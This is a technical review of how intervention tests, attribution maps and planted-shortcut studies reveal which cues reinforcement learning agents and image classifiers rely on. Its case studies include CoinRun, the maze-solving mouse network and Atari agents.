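A policy relies on a cue if changing that cue alone changes what the policy does, so the most direct test is to change the cue and run the policy. This test measures the policy's ordinary actions. Interpreting a preferred input requires the further assumption that those actions have the same cause as the output's maximum. But to run an intervention test, the experimenter has to find a way to change one cue and nothing else.

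To test whether a robot arm uses the position of a ball, an experimenter could move the ball in the simulator, which then draws a consistent image. The experimenter could also edit the camera image directly, painting over the ball and drawing a red disc somewhere else, but the disc might have no shadow or might cover a gripper that should be in front of it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe this difference for video games, where a hidden game state generates the pixels and the pixels determine the network's output. They point out that many attribution methods intervene on pixels. Blurring a patch, for example, produces an image the game could never render, and the network's response to it may mean little.

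They call a change a distortion if it alters pixels but not the state of the game. Changing the state is better, but it can alter more than the experimenter intended, which they call a fat-hand intervention. Moving the player, for example, changes its distance from every enemy at once. Their tests mostly use changes that should preserve the concept in question, such as reflecting the whole scene. An agent that responds to gaps in a wall should do so whether the gap is on the left or the right.

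### Testing claims based on attribution maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using attribution maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In all 46 claims, the papers treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the 46 claims (7 per cent).

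One of those three is the Seaquest finding of Rupprecht and colleagues, which came from generated scenes. The further evidence came from watching the agent play. For the other two, researchers changed the game. In Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual route, and the agent did not eat it. In Space Invaders, they turned a formation of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left. Both results suggested that the agents had memorised their moves.

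Other claims could hardly be tested at all. One said that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that. To avoid such claims, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, resulting in B

where X is a set of concepts visible in the image, R is what the agent has learned to represent, and B is behaviour over many frames. A preferred input could fill the same template: a red patch in the picture for "move left" implies that the policy has learned to detect red, resulting in movement towards red objects. The claim then predicts what will happen when someone adds a red cube, as Dai and colleagues did.

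Atrey and colleagues applied the template to Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Researchers often say that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the map strongly highlighted such a tunnel. When they reflected the bricks, either alone or with the ball and paddle, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel to the other side. Sliding the bricks to the left weakened the highlighting, and sliding them to the right strengthened it. The map therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. They compared only the maps, however, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels on both sides. Recording where it sent the ball would have tested this.

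Their other two tests used Amidar, in which the player walks along a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Since the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to tell how far it had got and repeat a memorised move. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran the agent 50 times per change, for up to 1,000 steps each time. Every change affected the reward, usually because the agent died early. The agent evidently relied on the score, which a human player could ignore, so the shortcut highlighted in the maps was real.

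However, the maps did not show how much harm each change would do. The highlighting of the score hardly varied, although the reward did. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting for a method that masks whole objects.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
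| Held at one value | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

According to the paper's text, these correlations are insignificant for all but one change, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The correlations are still weak, and even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Some of the correlation may be an artefact, because the team set the highlighting to zero after a death, when the reward also stopped growing.

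The last test concerned enemies, which seemed brighter on the maps when they were close to the player. On maps made by blurring, brightness was weakly correlated with distance for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant relationship, with a correlation of −0.13. On maps made by masking objects, none did. So closeness did not generally cause the brightness. The agent may still avoid nearby enemies, but Atrey and colleagues did not test this. They conclude that attribution maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it alone.

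### Comparing groups of agents

Attribution did better in Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to compare agents and then tested the comparisons. They used layer-wise relevance propagation and added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object. The score of object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · Σ_{p∈o} R_p⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

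where x runs over N = 50 observations and k over the units in the last hidden layer that together carry 90 per cent of the output's relevance. R_k is the relevance of unit k to the output, and R_p⁽ᵏ⁾ is the relevance of pixel p to that unit. They call an object's share of the total the agent's attention to it.

Every agent is scored on the same 50 observations, so differences between agents come from their weights. Comparing objects within one agent is less reliable because an object's size can also affect its share. Doubling the size of the ball in a Pong-like game raised the ball's share even in untrained networks.

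Ten Breakout agents were trained with each of four algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN had about 60 per cent of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. If these shares reflect how much the agents rely on the bricks, changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. When the bricks were recoloured, those agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

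In this test, the maps correctly predicted which agents the colour change would harm. The PPO agents performed no worse after the change, even though a fifth of their relevance was on the bricks, so a moderate share of relevance does not show that an agent depends on the bricks' colour. The test also does not show what the DQN agents used the bricks for. They may have needed the arrangement of the bricks and been unable to make it out in the new colour.

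The difference between the algorithms partly came from DQN's replay buffer, a store of past experience that it learns from repeatedly. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25 to 60 per cent. DQN agents with smaller buffers had similar scores but coped better with recoloured bricks, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. A technical setting such as buffer size can therefore change which cue a policy uses while its score stays similar.

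Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls. In one version the second ball earned nothing, and in another the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. They then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance, which was the first ball when the second was worthless and the second ball when it earned points. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still sometimes went for it, as its remaining share of relevance suggested they would.

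The test shows which ball an agent prefers, but not how it tells the balls apart. To test whether colour mattered, the team trained new agents with the white and yellow swapped, and the preferences stayed the same. But the software converts every frame to grey, and the usual formula turns this white and yellow into nearly the same grey (236 and about 226 out of 255). The opponent's paddle also always follows the first ball, so an agent could identify that ball by the paddle beside it, much like the Pong agents that use the opponent's paddle to position their own.

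### An arm that may not need to see the buttons

Their third case is closer to robotics. A simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints has to press one of four buttons, and the colour of a screen indicates which. The policy receives camera images and proprioception, and outputs a continuous control signal for each muscle. While the buttons stayed in the same places, the agents placed more relevance on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised the button positions and needed to see only the screen.

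They trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. These agents placed significantly more relevance on the buttons (p = 0.009), which the team takes as support for their suspicion. The paper states in one place that the team trained three agents per task, but this comparison used ten with fixed buttons and ten with moving ones. The paper also calls the test paired, although the reported p-value and effect size match an unpaired test of ten against ten.

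A bigger problem is that the agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the groups differ in skill as well as in what they had to learn. Agents that have barely learned to press a button may show relevance on the buttons for reasons unrelated to a successful strategy. Comparing the groups at equal scores, for instance by using earlier versions of the fixed-button agents, would help to separate the two explanations. The team found a difference in the same direction with gradient maps but did not consider it conclusive.

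A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed buttons. If the hand still went to the old positions, the policy would be relying on memorised positions rather than on seeing the buttons. If the hand followed the buttons, the suspicion of memorisation would be wrong, whatever the relevance scores were. Beylier and colleagues do not report this test.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

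Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents generally ignored the coin once it was no longer at the right-hand end of the level. The coin was therefore not the main cue, but the agents could have been heading either right or for the wall that had always been next to the coin. To find out which, the team made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so it was heading right.

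The value function, by contrast, was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. Gradient maps of the value function highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. Anyone who took those maps as evidence about the policy would have wrongly concluded that the agent was going to the wall. The maps also did not establish whether the coin mattered to the value function, and their signs were hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value.

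Visualisations do not seem to have prompted this discovery. Langosco and colleagues published their maps together with the behavioural results, and they cite no earlier map or feature visualisation that had exposed the problem. *Understanding RL Vision*, published the year before, described a feature that responds to coins, which would more likely have reassured readers than alerted them. The idea for a similar test in a maze came from thinking about training. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Hubinger proposed in 2019 that an agent might learn to go to a place if its goal was always there during training.

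Langosco and colleagues built that maze and trained a mouse in it with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Less variation was enough in CoinRun, where agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

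An agent can learn the wrong cue even when the cues don't coincide perfectly. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### Changing activations in the maze network

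Intervening on the network can test whether a particular hidden unit passes information about a cue on to the action. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, examined a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues that was trained with the cheese placed somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares.

In about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, this agent reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the corner or to the point where the paths divided. Three such distances predicted the outcome with 82 per cent accuracy. The agent relied on both the cheese and the corner, so a single picture labelled "cheese" or "corner" would have been an incomplete explanation of its choices.

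The team examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and found 11 that seemed to mark the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced those channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. The most likely action at the dividing point changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was elsewhere.

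The channels therefore affect the action largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's position. A second measurement, averaged over every square of 30 mazes, was less clear. Replacements from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent, and by 1.26 per cent when the position was random. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. So only the selected channels were sensitive to the cheese's position, but much of the change from replacing them had another cause.

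The team could also steer the mouse by raising a single activation out of 32,768, at the point in the grid that corresponded to a chosen square. This often worked, especially for squares near the mouse's usual route to the corner. They measured success by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the square, which was 0.647 for one channel and 0.695 for all eleven. Moving the cheese itself to the square worked better, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team had not found.

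Subtracting the cheese vector, the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese, weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. An experimenter who only added vectors, or only subtracted them, could have concluded that one of the two did nothing.

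### Removing and overwriting units in controllers

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) fixed blocks of neighbouring units at zero in three networks that output a continuous control signal, and measured the reward. Each network had 400 units in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second. One network's task was to swing a pendulum upright, another's was to swing up a pole mounted on a moving cart, and the third's was only to keep such a pole balanced.

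In the balancing task, removing any block of 120 first-layer units had no effect. In the swing-up tasks, removing such a block usually lowered the reward, but sometimes had no effect or raised it. Yet with the pole on the cart, removing just 20 particular units made the network fail. The team suggests that some units are unused, some duplicate others, and some work against each other. As with the filters of the Fetch arms, finding a clear preferred input for a unit doesn't show that the controller depends on that unit.

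Units in the second layer mattered most in the two tasks with a cart, while units in the first layer mattered most in the two tasks with a swing-up. Meyes and colleagues infer that the first layer represents the swing-up and the second layer represents the control of the cart. This inference is weak because they trained a separate network for each task, and another network trained on the same task might split these functions between its layers differently. They acknowledge that their results may not generalise.

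Setting a unit to a chosen value can show what it is able to do. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues look for units linked to aspects of movement, such as speed or turning. They run the trained policy and record how each unit's activity and each aspect of the movement vary over time. They then split both signals into frequencies and choose the unit with the smallest difference

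D = Σ_d Σ_ω (G_unit(d, ω) − G_movement(d, ω))²

where G is the strength of frequency ω in time window d. The timing of the two signals indicates whether a positive or a negative value should increase the movement. Finally, they overwrite the unit with a constant and see what happens.

The matching shows only a correlation, but overwriting the units tests whether they affect behaviour, and the effects were large. A person overwriting a few units by pressing keys raised a simulated car's success rate on unfamiliar, busier roads from 75 to 95 per cent, intervening in fewer than three steps per drive on average. A four-legged robot that could not see obstacles travelled 16.9 units of distance with this help and 6.6 without it. A two-legged robot trained only to move forward could be made to crouch, jump and do a backflip.

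These experiments link units to movements but not to cues. Overwriting a "turning" unit can show that it makes the car turn, but not whether the lane, another car or something else normally activates it. The backflip also shows that overwriting can make a network behave in ways it never does by itself. Li and colleagues tested only policies that receive measurements such as speed and distance, not policies that must find their cues in an image.

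### What an intervention test can miss

Changing a scene can produce one that the policy would never encounter. The score in Amidar never resets during play, so the agent's early deaths after a reset may partly be a reaction to an impossible display. One could test whether the agent relies on particular score values by showing scores that do occur in play, but at the wrong moments, and checking whether it makes the moves that go with those scores. Fixing hidden units at zero has the same weakness, whereas activations copied from another maze at least occur in that maze. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes may not work well on policies with memory, because the policy can remember the earlier changes.

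Changing one cue can also change others. Moving the cheese alters its distance from the mouse, its distance from the corner and the length of the path to it. Mini and colleagues had to separate these statistically. Of six distance measures, they kept only the three whose estimated effect had the same sign in all 2,000 regressions on different random parts of the data. Even when the cheese is placed at random, it sometimes lands in the training corner, where going to the cheese and going to the corner look the same.

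Removing cues one at a time can fail to reveal that a policy relies on them when the cues are redundant. Take the policy max(x₁, x₂), which acts on whichever of two cues is stronger. If both cues equal 1, removing either one leaves the action at 1, so an experimenter who tested them separately would see no sign that the policy uses either. Removing both reduces the action to 0. Testing combinations solves this problem but requires many more scenes as the number of cues grows. With ten cues that can each be present or absent, removing them one at a time takes ten comparisons, while covering every combination takes 1,024 scenes.

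An agent that reaches an object by chance can seem to prefer it, and chance can also hide a real preference. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, even an agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out, so they measured how well each agent could navigate as well as which object it reached. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. Their agents collected the real coin slightly more often than that, so the coin probably had some influence even on agents that mostly ran past it.

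A clean result also applies only to the kind of scene tested. With 114 passes through the wall out of 114, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above about 97 per cent, provided that future levels resemble the tested ones. This estimate does not apply to levels in which some other feature attracts the agent.

The most basic limit is that experimenters can change only the cues they think of. Langosco and colleagues tested the wall because they realised that "move right" and "move to the wall" would look the same in training. Attribution maps can suggest other cues to test. In Amidar, they highlighted the score display, which few people would otherwise have thought of changing.

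## Tests with planted shortcuts and human readers

A single success, such as the score display in Amidar, isn't enough to show how often pictures expose a shortcut, because nobody knows how many shortcuts similar pictures have failed to expose. To estimate the rate, researchers plant a shortcut in one network, leave it out of another, and check whether the pictures of the two differ. Some also ask people who don't know which network is which to find the faulty one.

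Without a planted cue, researchers often judge an attribution map by deleting the regions it highlights and measuring how fast the output changes. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the result depends heavily on what replaces the deleted regions. They scored maps for a breast MRI classifier by the network's average confidence during deletion, so lower scores were better. When they painted regions black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order of deletion scored 0.355, so the map looked barely better than random. When they instead blocked the regions inside the network, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. With a planted cue, the correct answer is known and doesn't depend on this choice.

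A network trained with a shortcut available may not learn to use it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned different cues from the same training procedure. Experimenters therefore need to change the planted cue and confirm that the network's output changes before they can count the cue's absence from an activation-maximisation image as a failure of the method.

### Agents with hints and a missing ship

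Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut in three Atari games by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels indicated the action that a strong agent would most probably take. The researchers then trained new agents to predict the strong agent's choices. Control agents saw random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

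The team's attribution maps, which measure the effect of blurring each part of the frame, clearly distinguished the two kinds of agent in all three games. Blurring the hint pixels is a small intervention on the planted cue, so the maps' success is unsurprising. A stronger check would be to light up the wrong hint pixel and see whether the agent followed it.

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use the maps by showing 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind, first without the maps and then with them. With the maps, the number who correctly chose the control agent as the more robust rose from 11 to 18, and the number who chose the other agent fell from 15 to 8. Five could not tell either time.

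With the maps, 21 students said the faulty agent mainly used the hint pixels. Since only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, at least three students noticed the shortcut without concluding that it made the agent less robust. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the agents again.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, planted the opposite kind of fault. They withheld an intended cue from a Space Invaders agent by hiding its own ship from it during training. They chose this fault because others were too easy to notice or had no effect on play. For example, an agent that could not see the barriers played normally because it had learned where they were.

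Their explanations are counterfactual states, which are altered frames meant to show what would make the agent act differently. One network compresses a frame while removing information about the agent's action. Another rebuilds the frame from the compressed version and a list of action probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the rebuilt frame. For comparison, the team searched 25 million steps of recorded play for a real frame that was similar from the agent's perspective but led to a different action.

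Sixty people took part, 30 for each kind of explanation. They watched a video of the normal agent and one of the faulty agent, and tried to identify which one was faulty. They then studied ten frames per agent, each paired with a generated altered frame or a real substitute, with the differences highlighted, and answered again. With generated frames, the number who identified the faulty agent rose from 17 to 27 out of 30. With real frames, it fell from 19 to 14, although a drop of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The paper's text reports that both kinds of explanation significantly improved identification, but its own table shows no improvement with real frames.

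Participants also had to say which of four objects the faulty agent could not see. After watching only the videos, nobody identified both the agent and the object correctly. After then seeing generated frames, 60 per cent did, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw real frames. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

But the generated frames rarely produced the intended action. When Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed such frames back to the same two agents, the normal agent chose the intended action in only 18 per cent of cases and the faulty one in 17 per cent. Huber and colleagues suggest that the frames still helped because they left irrelevant objects unchanged. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's frames, so participants could infer that the agent did not see it. The researchers had also adjusted a generator setting for the faulty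 agent to make the changes in its frames easier to see, which an auditor who didn't know which agent was faulty could not have done.

### Agents trained with different rewards

Huber and colleagues trained a generator more directly to produce frames that lead to a chosen action. They tested it on three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. The first received the game's usual reward, which is highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third only for staying alive. The generated frames led to the chosen action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the agent.

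Participants saw five important moments for each agent and named the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning up to one point per agent. The 30 people who saw no altered frames averaged 0.8 out of 3. The 28 who saw frames from Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw frames from the new method averaged 1.65. The table compares these scores with those from the earlier studies. Greydanus and Olson tested the same people before and after, whereas Huber compared separate groups.

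| Study | What people had to identify | Material added | Correct without it (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | The more robust agent | Attribution maps | 35.5 | 58.1 |
| Olson and colleagues | The agent that can't see its ship | Generated frames | 57 | 90 |
| Olson and colleagues | The agent that can't see its ship | Similar real frames | 63 | 47 |
| Huber and colleagues | Each agent's most important object | Frames from Olson's method | 27 | 39 |
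| Huber and colleagues | Each agent's most important object | Frames from the new method | 27 | 55 |

The improvement in Huber and colleagues' study may be partly due to exclusions. They recruited 30 people for each group and removed anyone who never looked at the altered frames, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. This removed seven people from the group with the new method and none from the group without altered frames, where nobody could fail the first check. The exclusions may therefore have left the other groups with more attentive people.

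Better knowledge of the agents' strategies also didn't help participants choose the right agent for a task, such as surviving longest. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice requires knowledge of the game as well. Robot designers would face the same problem if they correctly identified a cue but misjudged when it would fail.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers combined attribution maps with summaries of an agent's behaviour. It had 133 participants in four groups. Two groups saw random scenes from the agents' play, and two saw varied scenes in which the choice of action mattered most. Within each pair, one group also saw maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants gained points for naming objects that mattered to each of three Pac-Man agents and lost points for naming wrong ones.

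| Scenes shown | Average score without maps | Average score with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Important and varied | 2.5 | 2.55 |

The choice of scenes mattered much more than the maps. With random scenes, the maps may have done harm. The researchers' one-sided test for an improvement gave p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.035. With important scenes, people who saw the maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (2.13 points against 1.50), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

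In both Pac-Man studies, the researchers chose the agents' rewards and inferred the correct answers from them. However, an agent rewarded for eating power pills could memorise where they are instead of looking for them, just as the CoinRun agents rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right. A participant who correctly noticed such a shortcut would have been marked wrong. The hint pixels and the hidden ship are better tests because the researchers controlled the information each agent received.

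*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper on Pac-Man, found that people could match maps of important objects to the right scenes. This shows that people can follow such maps, but the agent had no planted shortcut, so the study didn't test whether the maps would help people discover one.

None of these studies tested activation maximisation, which might well miss a cue like the hint pixels because they are small and always in the same place. The random shifts and repeated blurring that Dai and colleagues used for their robot arms would suppress that kind of detail. This would be easy to test on an arm by adding a small hint to the corner of its camera image during training, confirming that the trained policy follows the hint, and checking whether the hint appears in the preferred input for each movement.

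### Planted faults in image classifiers

Researchers have run larger tests on image classifiers rather than controllers. A strawberry in a picture for "goose" is obviously suspicious, but readers have no similar expectation of what a picture for "move left" should contain, so the fault would probably be harder to find.

The most basic test removes what the network has learned and checks whether the picture changes. As Olson and colleagues summarise it, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some attribution methods gave the same results after researchers randomised the network's weights or training labels. Results that stay the same cannot reveal which cue the network learned. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a method's output can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong cue. The study tested attribution methods,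 so it provides no detection rate for activation maximisation.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained 12 normal classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and collected or trained 24 with various faults. For activation maximisation they used a technique called a caricature, which starts from a real image x and searches for

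x* = argmax f(x′) · f(x)

where f(x) is the list of activations that x produces in one layer and x′ is the image being optimised. The result exaggerates whatever that layer responds to in x. It is therefore tied to a real image, unlike the usual preferred input for an output.

A software measure of visual similarity, d, then compared the pictures. If z is the suspect network's picture of an image and z₁ to z₁₂ are the normal networks' pictures of it, the anomaly score is

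A = (average of d(z, zᵢ)) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ))

where the lower average covers all pairs of normal networks. Denain and Steinhardt averaged this score over 50 images and counted a fault as detected if the suspect network scored higher than every normal one.

Each method detected most of the ten networks with drastic changes in training, such as heavy noise added to every image. Many of these networks had noticeably lower accuracy, so an ordinary test would have exposed them. The table shows how many of the other 14 networks each method detected.

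| Fault | Networks | Caricatures | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger causes errors | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A number reveals the class in some or all training images | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.)

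Caricatures did slightly better than the attribution methods, detecting 7 of the 14 faults against 4 to 6. But they missed three of the four networks trained with a number that revealed the class, which is the fault most like a controller's shortcut. No method detected the missing class, which is comparable to a gap in the training of Rupprecht and colleagues' driving agent, which had rarely encountered careless pedestrians.

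An auditor can also detect a fault without finding its cause. With only 50 ordinary test images, caricatures detected all six networks that had a hidden trigger, so an auditor would have known that something was wrong without having seen the trigger.

Denain and Steinhardt therefore also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images affected by the fault. They measured the probability that an affected image would score higher than an unaffected one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For the three networks in which only some training images carried the number, caricatures scored between 40 and 57 per cent in every layer tested, while integrated gradients scored between 77 and 85 per cent. For hidden triggers, the attribution methods scored at least 94 per cent, while caricatures scored between 37 and 93 per cent, depending on the layer and the network. A method can therefore detect a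 faulty network well but locate the fault poorly, or the reverse.

### Can people name the planted trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could name the cause of an image classifier's wrong answers. They planted 12 trojans in the classifier, each a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. Patches and styles produced the planted answer in 82 to 100 per cent of test images, and objects in 31 to 43 per cent.

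They then used nine methods to synthesise images that would produce each wrong answer. Each method made 100 images per trojan, and software kept the ten that best met the method's objective, so nobody could select images that resembled the trigger. A different group of 100 people judged the images from each method, and another 100 judged the images from all the methods together. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time.

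None of the nine methods helped people find the trigger more than half the time. Four were versions of activation maximisation. Two of these built the image from wave patterns, and neither gave convincing evidence of success. The other two used a small network that turns each pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce smoother pictures. One maximised the output for the wrong answer and was among the best of the nine methods. The other maximised hidden units that strongly influenced the output, and it worked less well, partly because many of those units had little to do with the trigger.

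How the image is represented can therefore determine whether people find a shortcut, even when the network and the output stay the same. Neither version is more faithful in principle, since both are optimised for a high value of the same output. An engineer who tries only one and sees nothing suspicious may still have missed a shortcut. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together. The group that saw all the pictures did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

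No method worked for the style triggers. For a robot, the equivalent might be a tint from the lighting or the general texture of a simulator's images. Either would affect the whole view and have no outline for a reader to recognise.

Attribution had an easier task in the same study, because the researchers ran 16 methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most of them struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. An edge detector does well here because a patch with a picture on it has many edges. Denain and Steinhardt note that most of the methods still located the trigger approximately.

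### Reading preferred inputs without a planted fault

People may also find preferred inputs hard to interpret when there is no fault to find. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could interpret hidden units of an image classifier. Participants saw pictures of what a unit responds to, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with real photographs that strongly activated the unit, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The synthetic pictures were clearly informative, but real photographs helped participants more.

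That task only requires people to recognise a similar image, which they might do from something that merely accompanies the real cue. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to verification. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and predicted which square would change the unit's activation more. They were right 60 per cent of the time without pictures of what activates the unit, 68 per cent with synthetic pictures and 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds, such as real examples.

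The improvement of about 8 points shows that preferred inputs help people predict the effect of an intervention, but only a little, and no better than real images. Even if optimisation separates what drives a unit from what merely accompanies it, people still have to extract that information from the synthetic picture, and here they gained no clear advantage. Both studies concerned hidden units of a classifier, and participants did not have to predict an action or how a sequence of actions would change if a cue moved.

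### A console with known workings

With a planted cue, researchers know one fact about a network but not how the rest of it works. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) offers a test object whose workings are completely known. The paper presents two versions of the Atari 2600 console, written in software that can compute gradients. On all 64 games tested, both versions matched an existing emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on the screen.

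The idea comes from a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the processor was organised. Maier and colleagues want to make the same kind of check possible for gradient-based methods.

Their first example used Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, which would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect. The gradient was zero because the console places the cannon at a whole-numbered column, and an infinitesimal push cannot move it to the next one. For the gradient calculation only, Maier and colleagues replaced the jump between columns with a smooth transition. The new gradient was nonzero only at the edges of the cannon,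 and it correctly linked rightward movement to pushing right and not to pushing up or down.

The researchers knew the right answer before they chose the correction, so the example shows that one can check a gradient against known workings, but not that the corrected gradient would reveal unknown ones. They describe the study as qualitative, and they did not compare attribution methods or examine an agent. Because the gradients explain how the console turns joystick movements into images, they do not explain how a policy chooses a movement in response to an image.

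Connecting a trained policy to the console could help with activation maximisation. The search could alter the console's memory instead of individual pixels, and the console would then draw each image. This would prevent much of the noise that spoils searches over pixels. However, the search could still produce combinations of memory values that never arise in play, and it would not show which cues the policy uses to choose its actions.

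### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Most of these tests gave people or software information that an engineer examining a single controller would not have. Olson and colleagues told participants that one of two agents had a sensor fault and listed four objects it might not see. Casper and colleagues included the correct trigger among eight options. Denain and Steinhardt had 12 normal networks for comparison. If the training scenes always contain the same shortcut, 12 networks trained on those scenes may all learn it, and the shortcut will then look normal.

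An engineer who suspects a particular cue can test it by changing the scene, without using activation-maximisation images. These images would be most useful for finding cues that nobody has thought of. Tests with planted shortcuts provide the least evidence about this use, because whoever plants a shortcut already knows about it.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), tested explanation methods on the assumption that the user doesn't know which planted signal to look for. The methods were ineffective in that situation, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a normal model relied on the signal. The study covered attribution, methods based on named concepts, and methods that find influential training examples, but not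 activation maximisation.

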